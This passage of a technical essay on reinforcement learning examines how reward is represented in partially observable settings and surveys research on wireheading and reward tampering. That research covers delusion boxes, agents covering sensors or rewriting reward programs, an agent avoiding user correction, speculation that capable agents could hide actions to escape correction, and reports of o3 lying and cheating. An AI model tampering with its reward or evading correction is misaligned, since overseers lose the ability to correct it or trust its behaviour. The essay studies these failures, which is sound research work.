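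Behaviour alone cannot replace this check. Lu and colleagues prove that when an agent performs badly on a set of goals, one can construct a different world in which the same behaviour would be competent. Suppose the agent on the slippery floor switches at $k = 9$ instead of 7. It may believe that it succeeds nine times in ten, or it may have the right probability and reason badly from it. Choosing the first explanation requires assuming that the agent acts almost optimally by its own model. Richens and colleagues show that, under this assumption, their procedure recovers what the agent believes rather than what is true.

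### Why one reward is not enough

Agents such as MuZero usually learn from a single reward, not the range of goals that the theorem requires. With the loads back in the corridor, the best policy is to go right with a load and left without one, whether the slippery step succeeds seven times in ten or once in ten. An observer who saw only this policy therefore could not find $p$.

The agent's value function contains more information, because slipping delays the reward and so lowers the value of carrying a load in cell 2. But correct values for one reward do not always determine the transitions, as the false model of the three-state chain showed.

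An observer can infer a probability from a policy only where the best choice depends on that probability. Suppose the agent in cell 2 could choose between a certain reward of 0.6 and a single attempt at the slippery step, worth 1 if it succeeded. If it chose the attempt, an observer could infer that it estimated its chance of success to be at least 0.6. The agent never faces that choice under the reward for carrying loads.

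## Rewards that predictions of observations cannot express

A PSR of the corridor cannot express the reward, because the PSR's state is the same with and without a load. Baisero and Amato worked out which rewards have this problem and extended PSRs to express those rewards. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI-alignment researcher, started from almost the same example but concluded that designers should not use such rewards if the agent has to learn.

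### When the predictive state determines the reward

Baisero and Amato first show that in some POMDPs no function of the predictive state equals the reward. Their example has many hidden states and many actions but only one possible observation. Every test therefore succeeds with probability 1, so a single core test is enough and the predictive state is the number 1 after every history. Any function of that state, linear or not, assigns an action the same reward at all times, but the true reward can change with the hidden state.

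The corridor is a less extreme example. L0 and U0 have the same predictive state, but the reward on the next step is 0 from L0 and 1 from U0.

For rewards that are weighted sums of the core tests' probabilities, there is an exact condition. Let $U$ be the table of outcome vectors, with a row for each hidden state and a column for each core test. The predictive state is then $p(h)^\top = b(h)^\top U$, where $b(h)$ is the belief state. Let $R_a$ list the reward for action $a$ in each hidden state. If the designer gives the core tests the weights $w_a$, the agent's expected reward and the true one are

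$$p(h)^\top w_a = b(h)^\top U w_a \qquad\text{and}\qquad b(h)^\top R_a.$$

Baisero and Amato proved that a PSR represents the reward exactly, after every history, if and only if each action $a$ has a weight vector $w_a$ with $U w_a = R_a$, which means the reward for that action is a linear combination of the outcome vectors.

Their proof assumes that the agent can reach every hidden state, but the "only if" part needs a slightly stronger assumption. Suppose a fair coin is flipped at every step, the agent never sees the result, and the reward is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The expected reward is always ½, which a PSR can express, although the reward is not a combination of outcome vectors. The theorem holds if any two different reward functions give different expected rewards under at least one belief the agent can have. The corridor meets this condition because, for each of its ten states,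 some history makes the agent certain that it is in that state.

A PSR with as many core tests as the POMDP has hidden states can express any reward. A PSR with fewer core tests may be unable to express some rewards, but having fewer is one of the main attractions of PSRs.

### The best approximation in the corridor

When no exact weights exist, Baisero and Amato choose the ones that minimize the squared error over the hidden states. With the core tests in the order of the earlier table, the approximate reward in the corridor is

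$$\hat R = \tfrac12\,(-p_1 + p_2 + p_3 + p_4 - p_5).$$

It is hard to tell from this formula that anything is wrong. Computing it for each hidden state reveals the problem, since it gives ½ in L0, U0, L4 and U4, and 0 everywhere else. Each end pays the average of its loaded and unloaded versions. (The reward fitted to random movement in the section on successor features was ⅛, because an agent moving at random is rarely in the versions that pay. Baisero and Amato weight all hidden states equally.)

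Under this reward, an agent that stays at one end forever earns $\tfrac12/(1-0.95) = 10$, while an agent that walks back and forth from a pile earns about 2.7. The optimal behaviour is now to push against a wall instead of carrying loads. Other weights would not help, because any positive reward that is the same with and without a load has this effect.

Baisero and Amato checked 63 small tasks, 60 of them from Anthony Cassandra's online collection of POMDPs, and found that 8 fail the condition. In those 8, the largest error was between 0.5 and 1.33 times the largest reward, so across the 63 tasks the PSR's reward was either exact or badly wrong. Value iteration converged in reasonable time on six of the 8. The table shows the average return on the true task over 1,000 episodes.

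| Task | Random actions | Optimal (POMDP) | PSR with approximate reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| heaven/hell | 0.0 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| line4-2goals | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| load/unload (the corridor) | 1.2 | 4.5 | 0.6 |
| paint | −4.2 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| parr | 4.3 | 7.1 | 6.5 |
| stand-tiger | −122.3 | 49.2 | 0.0 |

In the corridor, the PSR planner did worse than random actions. But by its own approximate reward, it scored 9.1 and the truly optimal policy scored 2.6, so an agent with this reward would have no sign that it was failing.

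The figure of 8 in 63 comes from a collection of small, mostly hand-written problems. It does not show how common the failure is in large environments, where many hidden facts might affect reward without affecting what the agent sees.

### Adding expected rewards to the state

The repair is to predict rewards as well as observations. Baisero and Amato call the result a reward-predictive state representation (R-PSR). (*Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses almost the same name for something else, a latent state that predicts rewards but need not predict observations.)

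An R-PSR replaces tests with intents. An intent is a test $q$ followed by one more action $z$, and its value is the probability that the test succeeds times the expected reward for the last action:

$$r(qz \mid h) = \Pr(q \mid h)\, R(hq, z).$$

The last action can also be a token that the agent never takes and that always has a reward of 1. The value of an intent ending in this token is the probability of its test, so intents cover everything a PSR predicts. As in a PSR, there is a finite core set, the values of all other intents are weighted sums of the core values, and the agent updates the core values after each observation by the same kind of division.

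In the corridor, one useful intent is "left, see 'loading', then step left again". Its value is 1 from U1 but 0 from L1, because an agent starting at L1 reaches the pile with a load and earns nothing for the last step. The state therefore distinguishes the two situations that the PSR merged. After a single step left to "loading", the value of taking another step is ¼, the same expected reward that the belief state gave.

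In the corridor, a search for core intents yields an R-PSR whose state has nine numbers, compared with five for the PSR. The POMDP has ten hidden states, and an R-PSR never needs more core intents than the POMDP has hidden states. In all six tasks, planning with the R-PSR gave the same returns as planning with the POMDP, apart from sampling noise.

The repair gives up two advantages of PSRs. First, some entries of the state are now expected rewards, which the agent cannot check against its observations. Because Baisero and Amato keep rewards out of the history, the agent can learn these entries only if someone supplies rewards during training, and it cannot correct them afterwards. Second, a PSR is the same for all tasks, but the new state may need different intents when the reward changes.

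Baisero and Amato computed the core intents from a known POMDP and left finding them from data to future work. Their results therefore show that an R-PSR can represent the corridor's reward, but not that an agent could learn such an R-PSR from data.

### Kosoy's objection to unobservable rewards

*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) asks what an agent can learn when it does not receive its reward as a signal. Its opening example also has only one possible observation. The starting state has reward ½, the good state has reward 1 and the bad state has reward 0. In one possible world, the first of two actions always leads to the good state and the second to the bad one. In the other, the effects of the actions are reversed.

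The agent knows the reward of each state but not which world it is in. It cannot find out from its observations, however long it experiments, and the two worlds require opposite actions. With a discount factor of 0.95, an agent that knew which world it was in would earn 19.5, while one that considers both equally likely can expect only 10.

Replacing the true reward with its expected value given the history, which is always ½ here, hides the loss. The replacement doesn't change any policy's expected return, but every policy then scores the same, so the agent has nothing to learn. Kosoy therefore judges an agent by its regret, which is how much less reward it gets than it would if it knew the true environment from the start, and calculates the regret with the true reward.

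Kosoy doesn't object to rewards that the agent doesn't perceive when they occur. Someone in Dominica who gives money to prevent malaria in Africa will probably never see the result, but people can measure it. She objects to the example because no experiment could distinguish the good state from the bad one. She compares caring about the difference to valuing the welfare of a Flying Spaghetti Monster when the world would be the same whether or not it existed.

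### Rewards defined by observable consequences

Her solution is to assign rewards to what she calls instrumental states. An instrumental state specifies the probability of every sequence of observations under every way of acting. These probabilities make up a row in the system-dynamics matrix that defines PSRs. Two hidden states with the same probabilities are the same instrumental state, so L1 and U1 in the corridor are one instrumental state.

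An instrumental reward function assigns a number to each instrumental state and meets two conditions. First, if a state is a mixture of two others, such as a 50 percent chance of each, its reward must be the corresponding average of their rewards. Otherwise the reward would depend on whether the agent is in a mixture or in a single state that behaves like one, which no experiment can determine. Second, the function must be continuous, so that changes in predictions about the very distant future have very little effect on the reward.

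When a finite PSR exists, the only rewards that meet these conditions are weighted sums of the core tests' probabilities. For any fixed action, Baisero and Amato's condition for an accurate PSR therefore allows the same rewards as Kosoy's definition. Baisero and Amato treat the excluded rewards as a shortcoming of PSRs, while Kosoy treats them as a reason to choose a different reward.

Kosoy proves that for every instrumental reward function there is an experiment that estimates it. The agent follows some policy that is certain to stop eventually, then scores the resulting record. The average score equals the reward of the experiment's starting state. Conversely, any such experiment with a bounded score defines an instrumental reward function.

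Suppose an agent in the corridor gets a reward of 1 for being in cell 0, with or without a load. It can step right and then left, and score 1 if it sees "travel" and then "loading", which happens only if it started in cell 0. To estimate a weighted sum of core tests, the agent can run one at random and multiply the result by that test's weight and by the number of tests.

An experiment can destroy what it measures. Kosoy imagines an agent that wants a closed box to contain paperclips. It can pull levers on the outside to make mechanical arms bend scrap metal inside, and the sounds give it some idea of the results. It can also open a shutter and look through a window, but then the arms move chaotically and ruin the metal. The agent should look occasionally to learn how well its methods work, and otherwise keep the shutter closed and make paperclips it can't see.

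An agent can learn such a reward by experiment. Kosoy proves a regret bound for environments where the agent sees which state it is in but has to find out what that state means for its reward, and where no mistake is irreversible. The bound goes to zero as the agent's horizon gets longer, and is larger if the experiments take longer. In one of her examples, a robot sorts gold and silver balls by weight. It can tell the metals apart by sight but has to weigh some balls to learn which metal is heavier.

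When rewards are defined by observable consequences, each situation also keeps the same reward if the agent changes its model, for example from a one-state model of a coin to a two-state model. If the designer defines the reward only for the hidden states of one model, someone must decide how it applies to the next one. Kosoy leaves open how best to extend such a reward to all instrumental states.

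An agent's own destruction is a difficult case for her definition. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* describes a bodyguard robot that can save a person only by blocking bullets with its body. If the robot receives the same blank observation forever after its destruction, there is only one instrumental state for being destroyed. The reward in that state cannot depend on whether the person survived, so the robot has no reason to prefer a useful sacrifice to a useless one. Allowing unobservable rewards solves this but loses the guarantee of learning. The essay suggests that an outside adviser who knows which sacrifices are worthwhile might make it possible to allow such rewards and keep the guarantee, but does not prove it.

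### Why the two conclusions are compatible

Kosoy's argument is about learning, whereas Baisero and Amato's is about representation. In the corridor, the agent that plans with an R-PSR doesn't have to discover or test how loads work, because a designer has specified that a step out of U0 picks up a load and a step out of L4 delivers one. Given this rule, the agent can infer the load from its observation history.

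Without the rule, the corridor has the same problem as Kosoy's example. A second corridor could have the same cells and observations but give a reward of 1 only for pushing against the left wall, so the best policy is to stay at the left end. An agent with neither the rule nor any rewards cannot tell which corridor it is in. In Kosoy's example, the agent knows the reward of each hidden state but cannot use it, because it doesn't know which action leads to which state. For an unobserved reward to guide behaviour, the agent must know every step that connects its actions to rewards.

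Rewards during training can supply information that the observations lack. In the rival corridor, one push against the left wall with a load earns 1, while in the published corridor it earns nothing. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (2026) makes the point more generally. If reward counts as part of the observation, two models that differ only in reward become distinguishable, provided the agent's behaviour leads to a situation where their rewards differ.

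Kosoy also considers a wider class of "semi-instrumental" rewards, which may depend on the observation history as well as on the instrumental state. The corridor's reward belongs to this class, since the history determines the agent's belief about its load. But the class excludes very little, because, as Kosoy points out, every policy is optimal for some semi-instrumental reward. An agent pursuing such a reward must also remember the relevant history. In the corridor, once the agent has forgotten which end it visited last, no experiment on the observations can recover the load.

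### Rewards that are only sometimes visible

In many practical cases, the agent sees its reward only some of the time. For example, a household robot may get feedback only when its owner is at home. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) describes such cases with two linked processes. The environment produces a reward at every step, as in an ordinary MDP. A second process, the monitor, determines whether the agent sees that reward or only a symbol for "unobserved". The agent's actions can affect the monitor, for example by switching on a sensor, and monitoring may carry a penalty. The goal is to maximize the total reward, including rewards the agent doesn't see.

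If the robot spills water while its owner is out, the spill is as bad as if the owner were watching. The monitor affects only what the robot learns about the reward. Parisi and colleagues argue that separating the reward from the monitor is clearer than treating the owner's later complaint as a delayed reward, because the water may dry before anyone returns, and the robot could learn to spill it only where nobody will notice.

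They prove that an agent can learn an optimal policy in a finite environment if it can repeatedly reach every combination of environment and monitor states, it can see the reward for every action in every environment state under at least some conditions, and the monitor never reports a false reward.

They then compared several learning rules in a grid of nine cells. The reward was 1 at the goal, -10 in some cells, and -0.2 for each monitored step. An agent that treated unseen rewards as zero walked through the penalty cells while unmonitored and asked for monitoring only when it was about to reach the goal. A second agent, which ignored steps with unseen rewards, always asked for monitoring. In a version where the agent had to press a button to switch monitoring on, this second agent moved at random whenever monitoring was off.

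Learning a reward model was the rule that worked in every version. The agent kept the average reward it had seen for each action in each cell and used that average whenever the reward was hidden. It learned the optimal policy in all three grids, though an agent that always saw the reward learned up to twice as fast when rewards were noisy.

This rule depends on the agent seeing the environment's state. In the corridor, an average reward for each observation would be as misleading as the reward fitted to observation features earlier, even if the monitor always reported the true reward. Parisi and colleagues note that one can combine hidden states with hidden rewards, but their experiments do not include this case.

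### Rewards that the agent never sees

Some rewards may remain hidden whatever the agent does. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) considers all the environments that the agent could not tell apart from the real one, and looks for the policy that is best in the worst of them. In practice, the agent assumes the lowest possible value for any reward it can never see. In the paper's illustration, one path leads to gold, one to a snake, and a third to an outcome that the agent cannot observe. The agent learns to take the gold, even if the third path leads to a more valuable treasure chest.

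Pessimism alone would keep the agent from trying actions whose rewards are hard, but not impossible, to observe. Kazemipour and colleagues therefore combine it with a second learner, which makes the agent try actions with unseen rewards often enough to discover which rewards are observable. They prove that the number of samples needed to get close to the worst-case optimum grows only polynomially. The method also learned faster than an earlier algorithm on more than four dozen benchmarks. But if no reward is ever visible, as in Kosoy's example, pessimism gives no guidance because it makes all actions look equally bad.

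Neural networks can sometimes do better by guessing unseen rewards from seen ones. In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) trained a simulated robot to water eight plants in a room of 100 cells. The reward was 1 for watering a dry plant, −1 for a wet plant, and −0.2 for the floor. In one experiment, the robot saw its rewards only in the left half of the room. Its reward model was about as accurate in the right half as in the left, with an error ratio of 1.004, and the robot watered the plants in both halves.

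A worst-case agent that treated each cell separately would have stayed out of the right half and left the plants there dry. But the observations don't prove that the network's guess is right, because an environment where plants in the right half should stay dry would produce the same data.

Mohammedalamen and Bowling added cacti to the right half only, to show how the guess can fail. Watering a cactus carried a penalty of 1, which the robot never saw. It watered the cacti about as often as the other plants, although the network received a different code for them. The error ratio exceeded two billion, probably mainly because the error in the left half had become so close to zero.

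To make the robot more cautious, the researchers trained 500 reward models from different random starting points. These models mostly agree where the data determine the reward, but can differ widely elsewhere. The robot then learned a policy that did well according to the most pessimistic models in random samples of ten.

In a test with unfamiliar kinds of plants in the right half, the original robot watered one kind about four times per episode, although this varied greatly between runs. The cautious robots watered that kind about a fifth as often and watered familiar plants 16 to 30 percent more. But this caution depends on the models' predictions differing. If all 500 models had made the same wrong prediction about an unfamiliar plant, the robot would have watered it.

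## Valuing sensor readings or the state behind them

The watering robot could not see some of its rewards. An agent that sees every reward can have a different problem, because it may be able to change what it sees. Whether it has a reason to do so depends on whether its reward is based on a signal it receives, its present observation, a latent state, or a prediction of what some test would reveal.

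### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) imagined a "delusion box", a device between the world and an agent's sensors that turns each observation into whatever the agent has programmed. They asked which agents would use it. Their agents are idealized versions of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its history and plans perfectly. According to the wiki entry *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its own reward channel.

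The first agent maximizes reward, a number between 0 and 1 that arrives as part of each observation. Let $P$ be the probability it assigns to the existence of the box. If it tries to make the box report a reward of 1 forever, it can expect at least $P$ per step. If it leaves the box alone, it can expect at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, where $\bar r$ is the average reward it can earn honestly. This bound generously assumes that the agent would get 1 at every step in a world without a box. Using the box is therefore better once

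$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

The best agent in the corridor earns one reward every four steps, so $\bar r = \tfrac14$. It would use the box once $P$ exceeded 4/7, or about 0.57.

The second agent's goal is defined by its observations, and each step of delay halves the value of reaching it. If the goal is to see "unloading", an agent in cell 0 needs four steps on foot but only one with the box. The agent would use the box even if it thought the probability that the box exists was just over 1/8.

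The third agent earns utility by predicting its next observation correctly. It programs the box to output an easy sequence, much as an encoder can bring its prediction error to zero by giving every observation the same vector. The fourth agent earns utility by ruling out possible environments, so it needs observations it didn't expect. The box would show only what the agent had programmed, so the agent has no reason to keep using it. Ring and Orseau give informal arguments for these results, not full proofs.

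A reward-maximizing agent with a delusion box can falsify its reward and let all other information through, so it still knows what is happening around it. Ring and Orseau also considered environments that can modify the agent's code. In a special case, the best reward-maximizing agent with a delusion box behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its own code intact.

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, describe the problem using two rewards, an inner reward $\check r$ and the reward the agent receives, $r = d_s(\check r)$. The function $d_s$ depends on the state $s$ of the environment. If the agent sets its reward sensor to always report 1, then $d_s(\check r) = 1$ whatever the inner reward is. An agent that maximizes only $r$ has no reason to avoid this.

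### Utility computed on a learned model

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposes that an agent first infer a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then compute utility from the variables in that model. Hibbard arrived at this by examining his own motives. He cared whether his dogs were happy while they were out of sight, and he used his mental model of the house, not anything he could see at that moment, to judge that they were.

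His main example is a world with three hidden bits, $s$, $r$ and $v$. At each step, $r$ takes the previous value of $s$, $v$ takes the previous value of $r$, and $s$ becomes the XOR of the previous $r$ and $v$, flipped with probability 0.01. The agent observes $s$ and $v$ but never $r$, and it earns a reward of 1 each time it guesses $r$ correctly. It can also switch on a box that replaces both readings with values the agent chooses.

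With the box off, the agent can always guess correctly, because $r$ is the value of $s$ that it saw one step earlier. With the box on, it has to extrapolate from old observations, and every unexpected change in $s$ may throw off its later guesses. It would be right about 94 percent of the time after ten steps and 66 percent after a hundred. An agent that plans ahead therefore leaves the box off, although nobody told it to value accurate observations.

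Hibbard points out that once an agent in a deterministic world has an accurate model, it can predict everything without looking, so its utility function no longer gives it a reason to keep its sensors clear. He shows that the approach works in examples but does not prove that it works for a broad class of agents.

The proposal depends on the model being right. In a later note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) remarks that someone who models a pistol as a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. The proposal also depends on finding the right variable. The designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so the function identifies the variable by a description, such as "the variable that I don't observe", which the agent must match to a variable in the model. The description may match no variable,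 or several.

### Tampering with the reward or with its input

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two ways for an agent to obtain reward without doing its task. It can change the program that computes the reward, or the human feedback that trains this program. It can also leave the program alone and give it false information, as with the delusion box. An agent has an incentive to tamper if it is able to and if tampering increases the reward it is trying to maximize.

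The remedy for the first kind is to change how the agent evaluates its plans. An ordinary reward maximizer adds up the rewards that it will receive, so a plan that rewrites the reward program looks good. A current-reward agent scores every future state with the program it has now. With $\Theta_t$ for the program at time $t$ and $k$ for the present, the objective changes from

$$\sum_{t>k} R(s_t; \Theta_t) \quad\text{to}\quad \sum_{t>k} R(s_t; \Theta_k).$$

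Rewriting the program no longer raises the score, but the agent may still have an incentive to influence whether the program changes, because changes affect what it will do later. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a grid in which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the initial program mistakenly rewards rocks. The user corrects the program if the agent passes by, and the agent can also change it directly by stepping on certain cells.

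| Agent | What it does |
|---|---|
| Maximizes the reward it will receive | Rewrites the program to reward both, then collects rocks and diamonds |
| Uses its current program, and foresees that a new program would change its later actions | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Uses its current program, and plans as if it would always follow it | Passes the user, gets corrected and collects diamonds |
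| Treats the user's wishes as an unknown fact to learn about | Goes straight to the user, then collects diamonds |

The second agent doesn't rewrite its reward program but avoids having it corrected, which Everitt and colleagues also count as tampering. The third does what the user wants because its plans ignore the effect of a correction. These results assume, among other things, that the reward program affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people could read the program, the agent might rewrite it to convince them that it would cooperate.

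In a version of the grid for the second kind of tampering, the agent sees only four cells, and its reward is the number of diamonds it sees in the goal area. It can add fake diamonds to its view, like small pictures taped to a camera lens. It gets the most reward by filling all four cells with fakes and then going to the goal area.

Whether something counts as input tampering depends on the task. If the agent holds a picture in front of its camera, the camera still correctly shows what is in front of it. The picture breaks only the connection between what the camera shows and where the diamonds are. A designer therefore has to specify which features of the world matter before anyone can say that the agent has tampered with its input.

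Everitt and colleagues analyse Hibbard's idea as a reward that depends on the agent's belief state. They find that it removes the incentive to falsify observations if the reward program interprets the beliefs correctly and the beliefs reflect progress on the task. The second condition can fail in models that learn only to predict observations, as with the load in the corridor.

Further learning can also change how a model encodes its beliefs. For example, a model might represent 90 percent confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and after more training represent the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). A reward program written for the old format would then reward the opposite behaviour. An agent that foresees this may try to stop its own model from changing.

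### A card over the corridor's sensor

To compare these agents, we use the corridor without the load or the lamp, and the designer wants only for the agent to stand at the unloading end. The agent has a card that it can hang over its sensor or remove, and either action takes one step. While the card is up, the sensor always reads "unloading". The agent starts in cell 0, and the table gives the discounted return of two plans, with $\gamma = 0.95$.

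| The agent earns 1 for each step it begins when | Hang the card and stay | Walk to the unloading end |
|---|---|---|
| its sensor reads "unloading" | 19.0 | 16.3 |
| a switch under the floor of cell 4 sends a signal | 0 | 16.3 |
| removing any card would show it "unloading" | 0 | 16.3 |

An agent with the first reward covers its sensor with the card, because this produces the rewarded reading in one step, whereas walking takes four. The card blocks its view of the corridor, but the agent no longer needs that view to get the reward.

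The agent with the floor switch walks, because the card doesn't affect its reward. But its reward depends on the switch's signal, so it would cross two wires instead of finishing the walk if that made the switch send the signal. If crossing the wires took one step, it would be worth 19 too.

The agent with the third reward also walks, and crossing wires wouldn't help it. Its reward still depends on observations, but on the result of a test rather than the present reading. This is an instrumental reward function in Kosoy's sense, like the reward for paperclips behind a closed shutter. A predictive state representation can express it, because such a representation can predict the result of the test "remove the card, see 'unloading'". The card increases the number of core tests from five to ten, since the state must now record both the cell and whether the card is up.

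The agent could still cheat by putting a second card under the first, but a longer test would detect this. An agent that removes the top card at the real unloading end and walks left should see "travel" three times and then "loading", a sequence no fixed card can produce. A programmable delusion box could produce it, though. If the agent could enter a perfect simulation of the unloading end and never leave, every test would have the same result as at the real one. The two situations would be a single instrumental state, so the agent would value them equally. An agent that values test results therefore avoids only deceptions it could still uncover.

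### Reward models on latent states

Basing an agent's reward on a latent state removes the incentive to hang the card only if the latent state distinguishes a covered sensor from arrival. An encoder that receives one observation at a time gives both the same vector. If LeWorldModel's planner had the image of the unloading end as its goal, hanging the card would reduce the latent distance to the goal to zero. From cell 0, a planner that looked fewer than four steps ahead would find no other way to reduce it to zero.

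A recurrent model can distinguish the two situations, because removing the card shows "loading" in one and "unloading" in the other. It can learn this only from data in which the agent removes the card. Once an agent has learned to leave the card up, its new data contain no such cases, so keeping track of the cell behind the card no longer reduces the model's training loss on new data.

The reward model must also generalize correctly. Suppose it learned from data collected before the agent had a card, when the reading and the cell always matched. A reward model that depends on the reading fits these data as well as one that depends on the remembered cell. Their predictions differ only when the card is up, where the model that depends on the reading predicts a reward of 1 and the other predicts 0. The watering robot made a similar mistake when it treated cacti like the plants it had learned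 about.

The result depends on where the training rewards come from. If they come from the floor switch, the agent's first try with the card earns nothing, and training on that outcome corrects the reward model. If a program computes them from the sensor reading, the try earns a reward of 1, and the agent learns to hang the card.

The same reasoning applies to a Dreamer agent that infers that it is carrying a load. Its actor learns to maximize the reward that the reward model predicts from the latent state. As long as every reward in the data came from a pickup or a delivery, the predicted reward tracks the inferred load. If the agent discovers a way to trigger the reward signal without a load, the reward model learns to predict this reward too, and the actor learns to pursue it. So the agent pursues the inferred load only until its data show that it can get the reward without one.

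A designer could prevent this by freezing the reward model, which would make Dreamer a kind of current-reward agent. But if the rest of the model keeps learning, the frozen reward model may assign the wrong rewards to the new latent states, as in the example of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9).

Everitt and colleagues derived their results from causal diagrams. They left it to future work to turn the results into scalable algorithms and test them where tampering is possible. The diagrams can prove that an incentive is absent, but they can't prove that a trained network will respond to one that exists.

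### Finding the variable that people mean

In the corridor, the designer knows what the latent state should contain, but this is much harder to know for human values. Wentworth argues in *The Pointers Problem* (2020) that people's values concern latent variables in their own models of the world. For example, people want others, including those they will never meet, to be happy and not just look happy. They care about trees and friends, not about the light that reaches their eyes or the positions of molecules.

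Some of these variables may not correspond to anything. In Wentworth's example, a person values the happiness of ghosts, which do not exist. If an AI system tries to help this person using the person's model, it inherits the model's errors and may predict badly. If it instead uses its own, better model, that model may not contain the variable the person cares about.

Asking people what they want doesn't avoid the problem. An AI might ask them to rank pictures of possible worlds. They would rank a world low if the pictures showed mass graves, but might not notice a genocide that the pictures left out. The AI could then conclude that people want genocides to stay out of the news. People could instead rank the AI's possible actions, but they cannot predict all the effects of an action, and some actions may not fit into their model of the world at all, as genetic engineering would not have fitted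 into a premodern one. Observing people's behaviour is no better, because their choices reveal nothing about how much they value things that those choices cannot affect.

Wentworth doesn't think every case is hopeless. The concept of a tree picks out a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and examining one tree helps predict others. Even an alien with a very different model could find that pattern. The load in the corridor is similar, since anyone trying to predict the rewards will need something equivalent to it.

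But a designer still has to find it inside a trained network, whose variables are unlabeled. One could train a probe on examples that people have marked as "loaded" or "unloaded". If those people judged from camera images, a probe that detected whether a person would call the image "loaded" would fit the examples as well as one that detected the load itself. The two probes would differ only when the image misleads people.

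Kosoy cites de Blanc's 2011 work on "ontological crises", in which an agent has to translate its reward function when its model of the world changes. Her instrumental rewards need no translation, but they exclude some of the values that Wentworth describes. A person may prefer the real unloading end to a perfect simulation of it, and instrumental rewards cannot express that preference.

### Rewards from grounded signals

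Sutton's verification principle concerns how an agent checks its knowledge and doesn't determine what it should want. He told Patel that "The reward function is arbitrary", and gave the examples of winning for a chess program and nuts for a squirrel. In the 2025 preprint *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Sutton and David Silver, a leading developer of AlphaGo, suggest that the rewards of general-purpose agents could come from measurable quantities in the world, such as heart rate, exam results, profit or energy use.

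A neural network would combine these signals according to what the user asks for. It might use heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken for "improve my fitness", and the user's exam results for "help me learn Spanish". The combination would then be corrected over time according to the user's satisfaction. Silver and Sutton describe this as optimization on two levels, where the upper level optimizes user feedback and the lower level optimizes the measured signals.

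Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues that this plan would fail for sufficiently capable agents. If the reward depends on the steps a wearable tracker counts, the agent could take the tracker and attach it to a paint shaker, or force the user to exercise. The paint shaker example has the same structure as the card, since the reward depends on a reading that usually, but not always, reflects what the user wants.

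The upper level is meant to let user feedback correct such mistakes. However, an agent may also be able to influence this feedback, and Everitt and colleagues list feedback tampering among the ways to change a reward function. The proposal therefore relies on people noticing the problem and remaining able to intervene.

Byrnes agrees that developers can now correct an agent that misbehaves by switching it off and changing the reward. He expects this to fail once agents can plan well enough to anticipate the correction and work around it, for instance by hiding what they are doing. In a comment on the essay, he explains that he means future agents in which reinforcement learning plays a much more central role than in systems like OpenAI's o3, whose dishonesty he expected developers to fix by ordinary means. The disagreement is mainly about whether human correction will keep up with agents'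 abilities, which no experiment with present systems can settle.

### Does an agent value its reward?

In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, alignment researcher Alex Turner questions an assumption behind much of this debate, that agents trained with reward will want reward. He argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, so a trained agent need not want reward, just as people need not want whatever activates the reward circuits in their brains. Ring and Orseau's agents maximize future reward by definition, so their results do not automatically apply to trained networks.

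Byrnes gives an example of how the two can differ. Many people avoid addictive drugs because they expect to become addicted, even though the drugs would be highly rewarding. Some alcoholics even take disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, in effect editing their reward function to match their values. Similarly, many reinforcement learning agents evaluate plans with a learned value function and consult the reward only after acting. An agent that has practiced walking to the unloading end for years may value arriving there and give the card no value, even if the card would earn it more reward.

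*Steve Byrnes's Shortform* makes a related point about reports that o3 lied and cheated. These cases came from ordinary use, when the model receives no reward, though many people called them reward hacking. The model may have earned reward by cheating in training, but Byrnes notes that outsiders don't know whether it did.

Turner's argument does not show that agents will leave their rewards alone. If the corridor agent hangs the card early in training and its reward depends on the reading, each step under the card raises the value of hanging it, and the agent learns to do so. The agent's values therefore depend on what it happened to try and in what order. The fact that an agent's values can depart from its reward is not reassuring for a designer either. Byrnes uses the drug example as a warning, since an agent that changes its reward function to protect its own values has escaped its designer's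 control.

The agent's model still matters under this argument. Reward can strengthen a preference for arriving over covering the sensor only if some part of the agent responds differently to the two. If the latent state represents both with the same vector, the agent assigns them the same value, whatever its training history. An agent therefore cannot come to value deliveries if its state omits the load, or care whether the lamp is on if its state omits the lamp. Even if the state contains all of these, training still has to determine which of them the agent pursues, and the sensor reading will usually be among the candidates.
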